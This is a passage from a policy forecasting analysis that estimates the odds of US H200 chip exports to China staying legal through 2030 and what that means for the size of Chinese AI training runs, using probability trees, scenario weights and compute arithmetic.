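Multiplying the first two chances gives a 76 per cent chance that access is legal on the day the next president takes office. Weighting the Democratic and Republican branches by each party's chance of winning gives a 58.5 per cent chance that it is then kept (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.75). The chance of both is therefore 44.5 per cent (0.76 × 0.585). Reopening in the 24 per cent of cases where access had already closed adds 3.6 points, for a total of 48 per cent.

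The defence bill's chip provisions probably have about an 85 per cent chance of becoming law. This is higher than Steinhauser's figure because it reflects the approval, which he had not yet heard about. Even the strictest public version would let BIS license the H200 again after sending Congress a strategy, and an administration that wants the sales would probably send one. The remaining 5 per cent allows for a late ban on the H200 or a freeze that officials never end.

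**The rest of Trump's term.** Trump has defended both the sales and Jensen Huang, and his administration did not change the rule during the November scandal. The 20 per cent chance of closure consists of 13 points for executive action and 7 for a law. BIS could end access after proof that an approved buyer had supplied China's military, or during a trade dispute. A law is less likely because Congress would probably have to attach the ban to a bill that Trump needed.

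The truce's expiry in January adds only 3 percentage points to the risk that H200 sales end, assuming a 15 per cent chance that the truce lapses and a 20 per cent chance that BIS then ends the sales. Treasury and White House officials keep a joint record of China's promises, and some think China has "overpromised and underdelivered", according to a former official quoted in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). But American buyers cannot replace Chinese suppliers quickly. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites research on the 2018–2019 trade conflict in which firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. At that pace, China would keep much of its leverage for the rest of Trump's term.

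**The 2028 election.** Democrats have just won a historic midterm, but the party that does well in a midterm often loses the next presidential election. Republicans took the House in 1994 and 2010, and the sitting Democratic president won re-election two years later both times. Trump cannot run again, so those elections are a weaker guide to 2028. The estimate used here is a 55 per cent chance that Democrats win the presidency, which gives them a small advantage.

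**The next president.** A Democratic president is more likely to keep the sales legal than party leaders' attacks on them suggest. By 2029 the H200 will be an old chip, and Huawei may sell something comparable, so a new administration might leave the rule alone and concentrate on stronger chips. A Republican could do the same with less opposition from their own party. If access is already closed, either president would have to defend reopening it, and a statute banning the sales would make reopening harder still.

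The last two branches affect the result most. The chance of legal access at the end of 2030 would fall to 38 per cent if a Democrat were certain to win and rise to 61 per cent if a Republican were. Lowering the estimate for Trump's remaining term from 80 to 65 per cent reduces the result by only 6 points, partly because many of the policies that Trump might end would not have survived his successor.

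The chance that licensing is never interrupted is much lower. The defence bill has perhaps a 30 per cent chance of interrupting it, mostly through a temporary freeze, since the House's version contained one. After that, the chance of no closure during the rest of Trump's term might be 75 per cent, slightly below the 80 in the tree because this estimate also counts brief closures. With the same 58.5 per cent for his successor, the result is about 31 per cent. A constant hazard rate of 0.29 would give the same result, but it would imply about a 95 per cent chance of no interruption through January 2027, whereas these estimates put that chance nearer 70.

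### Weights for the five outcomes

Dividing the total among the five outcomes requires a few more judgements. If sales are legal in 2030, there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that BIS will have raised the ceiling. If it hasn't, there is perhaps a 25 per cent chance that deliveries will reach 100,000 a year. The tree already separates closures by executive action from closures by statute during Trump's term. Under his successor, BIS would probably be responsible for five out of six closures, since a president who opposes the sales would not need Congress to end them.

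The weights below are judgements, rounded to the nearest 5 per cent. The ranges are also judgements, with no statistical meaning, and show how far someone with the same evidence could reasonably disagree.

| Outcome at the end of 2030 | Weight | Range | News that would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and substantial | 10% | 3–20% | Beijing approves several hundred thousand chips at once |
| Legal, few delivered | 25% | 15–40% | BIS keeps issuing licences while Nvidia stops making the H200 |
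| Closed by executive action | 35% | 20–50% | A Democrat who has promised a ban leads the 2028 race |
| Closed by statute | 15% | 5–30% | Congress bars BIS from spending money on H200 licences |
| Widened | 15% | 5–25% | BIS proposes a ceiling above 21,000 TPP |

Substantial sales of H200-level chips get the lowest probability because they depend on the most conditions. Washington must keep the rule, Beijing must admit more chips than it did in 2026, and the chips must still be in production. IAPS estimated that the cumulative limit on exports would grow by 150,000 H200-equivalents a quarter at first and then level off, so heavy Chinese buying in 2027 and 2028 would reduce the number of chips that could be exported in 2030.

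Nvidia's caution supports the same conclusion. On the day it announced its halt, the company also said its board had formed a panel to oversee national security policy and compliance with export controls, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. If Nvidia puts licensed Hopper chips back into a quarterly sales forecast, this weight should rise. If the final defence bill bans new chips at the H200's level, the weight should fall to 2 or 3 per cent, even though selling the H200 would remain legal.

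The "few delivered" outcome is worth taking seriously because it resembles the position in December 2026. It also requires less agreement than any other outcome, because nobody has to repeal the rule, defend it in public or buy many chips. It would become less likely if Beijing began approving large imports, or if a new president decided that an unused permission was easy to cancel.

Executive closure is the most likely single outcome because BIS can act within days and the next president may well dislike the policy. Most of its 35 per cent probability falls in 2029 and 2030. Before then, the clearest warning would be BIS revoking licences already granted to a large buyer such as Tencent. The probability would fall if the Republican nominee defended the sales. It would also fall if there were evidence that Chinese factories were making large numbers of chips as good as the H200, because a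 ban would then achieve less.

A statute is less likely to end the sales because none of the bills that have advanced would ban the H200 outright, and Trump could veto a stricter one. A Democratic president with a Democratic Congress could sign a ban in 2029, but could also have BIS stop the sales without taking up Senate time. The estimated probability of a ban by statute would fall if the final defence bill only repeated the January rule's conditions.

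Access could widen to stronger chips by 2030 despite the recent scandal, because four years is a long time to keep a limit based on a 2024 chip. Trump has said that China might buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, and a president who wants Chinese developers to depend on American technology will eventually have to offer something newer than the H200. The Business Times' article argues that the bills would stop a future president from trading controls away in negotiations. A permanent ban on stronger chips would do that, and could cut the chance of widening to about 5 per cent, but an 18-month ban would expire with most of the forecast period still to come.

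The text of the defence bill, expected within days, will be the first test of these estimates. If it cancels existing licences and freezes new ones until the administration delivers the strategy, the chance of uninterrupted access would fall close to zero once the bill became law. The chance that sales are legal at the end of 2030 would fall only from 48 per cent to about 46, provided the administration seemed likely to deliver the strategy.

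## How the odds of reversal change projections of Chinese training runs

Projections of Chinese AI development usually depend on how many chips Chinese developers have, which the legality of H200 sales affects only indirectly. A common measure of a model's scale is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. Forecasters write these totals in shorthand, where 1e27 means 1 followed by 27 zeros.

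### From chips to training compute

The basic formula is

training compute = chips in one run × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

An H200 can carry out up to 9.89e14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its speed on 8-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that a developer achieves in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 H200s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, the total is

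100,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.4e26 FLOP

xAI used roughly 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest known model in September 2025, according to an estimate cited in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The 100,000 H200s would need 146 days to match it.

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result. The 100-day run would reach 6.8e26 in 8-bit arithmetic if utilisation stayed the same. The developer could also train for longer, but the research group Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to go beyond about nine months. 100,000 H200s using 16-bit arithmetic would reach about 9e26 in that time, just short of 1e27.

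The number of chips used in one run is the hardest to estimate, because it is much smaller than the number in the country. Tencent and ByteDance, which received the largest reported US approvals, would get half their chips from Nvidia and half from AMD. The two makers' chips use different software, so a developer would struggle to combine them in one run. Developers also need chips for experiments (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Even if Tencent received all 75,000 of its Nvidia chips and trained one model on them for 100 days, the run would use only 2.6e26 FLOP.

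Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a rough guide to what Chinese developers could do without the H200. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that its chips have the same combined peak performance as 81,000 H100s. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two chips have the same peak performance. A 100-day training run at Horinger would reach 2.8e26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, or 4.8e26 FLOP if the site grows to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, as Epoch projects.

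In practice, developers would probably get less from Huawei's chips because the company's software is still immature. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Based on Chinese job advertisements, Epoch AI guessed that developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely for the main stage of training large ones. Without licensed H200s, the largest Chinese training runs would therefore depend heavily on older Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

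### Stock and flow

A reversal stops new deliveries but does not remove the chips already installed, so the number of chips in China at the end of 2030 depends on how long deliveries lasted.

The table assumes that 100,000 licensed H200s are in mainland China at the end of 2026, near the upper end of what reported deliveries suggest, and that another 200,000 arrive each year while sales stay legal. That rate would be a big increase on 2026, and four years of it would bring the total to 900,000, roughly the limit under the January rule. It also assumes that a tenth of the working chips fail or go out of use each year.

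| US ends sales | Licensed H200s delivered by the end of 2030 | Still working | 100-day run on all working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 200,000 | 133,000 | 4.5e26 |
| January 2029 | 500,000 | 358,000 | 1.2e27 |
| Not before 2031 | 900,000 | 718,000 | 2.5e27 |

If the US ends sales in January 2029, China would still have half as many working H200s at the end of 2030 as it would with uninterrupted sales. The cutoff would not affect a model trained in 2028.

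The date of a reversal can therefore matter as much as its probability. Suppose two forecasters both see a 50 per cent chance that the US ends sales before 2031, but one thinks the end would come in mid-2027 and the other in January 2029. The first should expect about 425,000 working H200s at the end of 2030 and the second about 538,000. To reach the second figure without changing the date, the first forecaster would have to lower the chance of a reversal from 50 to 31 per cent.

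Buyers who see a reversal coming can also speed up their orders. According to Epoch AI, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign units of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need, before the US restricted HBM exports in December 2024. If a candidate who had promised to end H200 sales won in November 2028, Chinese companies would have more than ten weeks to import chips before the inauguration. How many they could import would depend on Beijing and on how many Nvidia had ready.

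The last column of the table shows the largest training run possible if one developer controlled all the licensed H200s. If the largest buyer held a fifth of them and sales were uninterrupted, it could train a model with about 4.9e26 FLOP in 2030, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4. To use much more compute, it would have to train for longer, use 8-bit arithmetic or add other chips.

### Combining scenarios with weights

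A projection that covers several policy futures needs a probability for each, called a scenario weight. As a simple example, suppose that the largest Chinese training run would use 1e27 FLOP without H200-level access and 4e27 FLOP with it. With 16-bit training, the larger run would need about 1.2 million H200s to finish in 100 days, which is more than the January rule allows, or about 430,000 to finish in nine months.

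If access has a weight of 20 per cent, the arithmetic mean is

0.8 × 1e27 + 0.2 × 4e27 = 1.6e27

The geometric mean multiplies the two results, each raised to the power of its weight:

(1e27)^0.8 × (4e27)^0.2 ≈ 1.3e27

The median is 1e27 because the smaller run has more than half of the probability. It stays at 1e27 until the probability of access reaches 50 per cent, then jumps to 4e27.

News changes these summaries by different amounts. If the weight on access rises from 20 to 30 per cent, the arithmetic mean rises 19 per cent to 1.9e27. The geometric mean rises by a factor of 4^0.1, or about 15 per cent, to 1.5e27, and the median stays the same.

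The arithmetic mean suits quantities that add up, such as the electricity Chinese data centres will need or the money developers will spend on chips. It is a poor guide to how good the largest model will be, because each doubling of training compute tends to bring a roughly similar improvement. The geometric mean is better for that purpose because it gives a doubling the same weight at any scale. The median is useful to someone who has to plan for a single most likely future and can tolerate being wrong.

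None of them suits someone who is worried about a Chinese model above a certain size. In this example, the chance of a run above 2e27 is 20 per cent, which neither mean shows. A reader could also mistake the geometric mean of 1.3e27 for a prediction, although neither scenario includes a run of that size. It is safer to publish the two scenarios and their probabilities next to any average.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest when it was written, which is almost exactly fourfold growth each year for five years. If Chinese runs grew equally fast, the whole gap between 1e27 and 4e27 would amount to one year of growth, and putting ten more percentage points of weight on access would bring the geometric mean forward by about five weeks. Small revisions to the odds of a reversal therefore have little effect,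 at least on the projected size of the largest run.

Under the same projection, 1e27 and 4e27 are probably low for 2030. If it starts from a model the size of Grok 4, the largest run of 2030 would be about 5e29, more than 100 times the larger figure. The example still illustrates the arithmetic, because everything except the absolute totals depends only on the ratio between the two runs.

### From legal access to chips delivered

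The estimates gave a 50 per cent chance, after rounding, that sales of H200-level or stronger chips would be legal on 31 December 2030. The larger training run depends on how many chips have arrived by then, so that probability would be the wrong weight to give it.

This section regroups the five outcomes by how many chips reach China. Of the 50 percentage points on closure, about 20 cover cases where sales are already illegal when the next president takes office. The other 30 cover closures under that president, and perhaps a third of these would follow two years of large deliveries. Large deliveries might also come early and then fall off while sales stayed legal, for example because Nvidia stopped making the H200. Perhaps 5 of the 25 points on "legal, few delivered" cover this case. If BIS allows stronger chips, Beijing might still keep most of them out, so only 10 of the 15 points on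 that outcome count toward large deliveries.

| Deliveries of licensed chips | Weight | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Few before 2031 | 65% | 1e27 |
| Many in 2027 and 2028, then few | 15% | 2.5e27 |
| Many through 2030 | 20% | 4e27 |

The run in the middle row is halfway between the other two because, in the earlier example, half of the additional chips arrive before 2029. The arithmetic mean is 1.8e27, the geometric mean is 1.5e27 and the median is still 1e27. With a 50 per cent weight on the larger run, the two means would be 2.5e27 and 2e27, both more than 30 per cent higher. Most of that difference comes from Beijing's import limits and Nvidia's caution.

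The last row combines H200s with stronger chips, which would probably support a larger run than 4e27. A higher figure in that row would raise the arithmetic mean the most and would not change the median.

### Why the channels move together

Chinese developers also get computing power from abroad by renting chips, smuggling them and importing the machines and memory that domestic chipmakers need. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 per cent to China's own computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total.

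A forecaster can multiply together the chances that the US closes each channel only if those decisions are independent, and the events of November 2026 suggest that they are not. The Megaspeed scandal gave all three chip-control bills new momentum at once, and Banks and Warren called for laws that would "cut off the various pathways through which China accesses advanced chips", The Korea Times reported. A president who ended H200 sales because of the military risk would have the same reason to tighten the other controls.

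There is also evidence that the channels can move in opposite directions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) noted the "mixed signals" of January 2026, when BIS opened a path for the H200 while Congress was growing more interested in restricting remote access. In November, Bessent ruled out further limits on H200 sales and pointed out that "the remote access has been curtailed", according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). He treated tighter control of one channel as a reason to leave another alone. China might also import more H200s if its companies could no longer rent chips abroad.

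The link is therefore likely to be weak while Trump is in office and stronger under a successor who wants to restrict China's access to chips generally. The 50% chance of closure includes about 30 percentage points for closure under the successor, so a projection for 2030 should assume a fairly strong link.

The run in the example with a 20 per cent weight on H200 access can be split by source. Domestic chips and the existing stock support a run of 0.6e27. The other channels add 1e27 if US controls on them stay loose (a 40 per cent chance) and nothing if the controls are tight. H200 access adds 3e27. The largest run still averages 1e27 without H200s and 4e27 with them.

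If the decisions are independent, controls on the other channels are tight in 60 per cent of cases, whether or not H200 sales continue. In the correlated version, they are tight in 70 per cent of cases when H200 sales have ended but only 20 per cent when sales continue. The overall chance of tight controls is 60 per cent in both versions.

| H200 sales | Other channels | Largest run | Weight if independent | Weight if correlated |
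|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended | Tight | 0.6e27 | 48% | 56% |
| Ended | Loose | 1.6e27 | 32% | 24% |
| Continue | Tight | 3.6e27 | 12% | 4% |
| Continue | Loose | 4.6e27 | 8% | 16% |
| *Arithmetic mean* | | | *1.6e27* | *1.6e27* |
| *Geometric mean* | | | *1.2e27* | *1.1e27* |
| *Median* | | | *1.6e27* | *0.6e27* |

The arithmetic mean does not change, because the contributions add up and each is as likely as before. The extremes become more likely, and the chance of the largest run doubles. The median falls by more than half, but only because the probability of the smallest run had been just below 50 per cent. With so few scenarios, a very small revision can move the median a lot.

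The correlation also makes news about the H200 more informative. If the US ended H200 sales, a forecaster who treated the channels as independent would lower the expected run from 1.6e27 to 1e27. One who allowed for the correlation would lower it to 0.9e27, because tighter controls on the other channels would also be more likely. If sales were certain to continue, the first forecaster would expect 4e27 and the second 4.4e27.

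Equipment controls take years to reduce output, so their correlation with a reversal of chip export policy matters more for a run in 2030 than for one in 2028. But enforcing existing US controls could reduce Huawei's production even without new ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. It expects half of the total to use slower memory and most of the rest to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which better enforcement against smuggling would reduce Huawei's output as well as the supply of finished Nvidia chips.

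Khan and colleagues assume that China would keep smuggling Blackwell chips if it could buy only H200s, but would not need to if the US allowed the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell. If BIS raises the ceiling, licensed sales may replace some smuggled chips, so a forecaster should not count both in full.

### What the published projections assume

Most published projections assume a certain volume of US chip exports without estimating how likely it is. Khan and colleagues, writing just before Trump announced the H200 sales, set out nine export scenarios but gave none a probability. They compared how much computing power the US and China would get from chips made in 2026. With no exports or smuggling, the US would get 21 times as much as China in 8-bit arithmetic, or 49 times as much if its developers could fully use Blackwell's 4-bit speed. Unlimited H200 exports would cut the first ratio to between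 1.3 and 4.0, and the second to between 2.1 and 6.7.

These scenarios assume that Chinese companies would buy as many H200s as their budgets and government subsidies allowed. Khan and colleagues noted that Beijing had placed no restrictions on the chip, but that changed within weeks. The January rule then capped the volume of exports. Exports were not unlimited in 2026, and they are unlikely to be in later years unless BIS drops the cap.

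The average US compute lead across scenarios depends on how it is calculated. If unlimited exports had a 20 per cent weight, and the US had 4 times China's compute with them and 21 times without them, the average lead would be 17.6 times. Averaging China's compute as a share of the US total instead gives about 9 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of only 11 times. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. The geometric mean gives a lead of 15 times whichever country's compute is the numerator, which is another reason to use it for comparisons between countries.

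Other projections start from the January rule's cap. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated in March that the rule could permit up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2026), had reached much the same figures as Khawam in January, with a limit of almost 900,000 H200-equivalents and Chinese output of less than half that. Both estimates were reasonable guides to how many chips BIS would license, but not to how many would be delivered.

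Estimates of Chinese production also differ. The first comparison implies domestic output of about 250,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, and the second implies a little under 450,000. Epoch AI estimates 880,000 for Huawei alone. Its estimate may be higher partly because it includes foreign memory and slower domestic memory. Huawei's reported shipments in the first half of the year also fit Epoch's estimate better than the other two.

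The delivery weights above imply an average of about 320,000 licensed H200s by the end of 2030, assuming totals of 100,000, 500,000 and 900,000 in the three rows. The next table compares that average with each estimate of Chinese output in 2026.

| Source for Chinese output in 2026 | Exports at the cap, as a multiple of that output | 320,000 chips, as a multiple of that output |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 4 | 1.3 |
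| CNAS | Over 2 | Over 0.7 |
| Epoch AI (Huawei only) | 1 | 0.4 |

The last column still flatters the H200, because it compares four years of imports with a single year of domestic production.

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that sales at the full cap of 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected 2026 baseline, while 320,000 chips would raise it by about 90 per cent. The first figure implies a baseline of about 356,000 H200s or fewer, which looks like a year's new supply. The installed stock is much larger. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, describes two independent estimates of roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, although the people who made them claim only to be within a factor of ten. Exports at the full cap would add about 32 per cent to that stock, and the average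 of 320,000 chips would add about 11 per cent.

IAPS also estimates that 280,000 H200s would have given DeepSeek as much computing capacity as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a November report that puts Horinger's capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, which implies that Colossus 2 had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by then. The two groups may measure the site differently, but new construction probably explains most of the gap. If a Chinese company received 280,000 H200s over two years, the site it was trying to match would have grown several times larger in the meantime.

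Licensed chips would make more difference to how many people Chinese companies can serve than to their largest training runs. IAPS calculates that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. Chinese companies could get this benefit from far fewer chips than they need to train a leading model, but an estimate based only on the largest training run would not include it.

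All the cap-based projections treat H200 imports as an addition to domestic production. Khan and colleagues justify this by arguing that Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand, so Huawei would sell every chip it made even if its customers could also buy from Nvidia. That seems right while the shortage lasts. If Chinese output grew enough to satisfy domestic buyers, some H200s would replace Huawei chips, and China's total chip supply would grow by less than the number of H200s delivered.

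The scenario with stronger chips has the largest effect. In an earlier analysis, the Institute for Progress estimated that the US would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. According to a summary by Khan and colleagues, allowing the B30A would result in a US lead of 4 times in a conservative scenario and a Chinese lead of 1.1 times in an aggressive one. The 15 per cent weight on a higher ceiling therefore accounts for much of the chance of a very large Chinese run. The number of chips that Beijing and the US would each allow matters just as much in this scenario, but there is no precedent from which to estimate it.

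Forecasting platforms instead ask for a single probability. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative reported a consensus of 55 per cent that an organisation outside the United States would train a model with at least 1e27 FLOP before June 2027, compared with 81 per cent for a US organisation. The first figure includes companies in every other country, so the chance for China alone must be lower. Each forecaster also had to make some assumption about chip exports. Those assumptions cannot be recovered from the consensus, so any adjustment of the 55 per cent for the news that Nvidia has stopped shipping would be guesswork.

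For 2030, Chinese production may matter more than any of these assumptions about exports. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made HBM, it would produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. At that rate, 900,000 H200s would equal almost a year of its output. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory makers, Huawei would produce 12 million to 18 million in 2030, and the same H200s would equal less than a month of output. Epoch thinks Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even in the optimistic case. Comparing several estimates of Chinese memory production, rather than relying on one, would probably improve a 2030 forecast more than refining the odds of a reversal.
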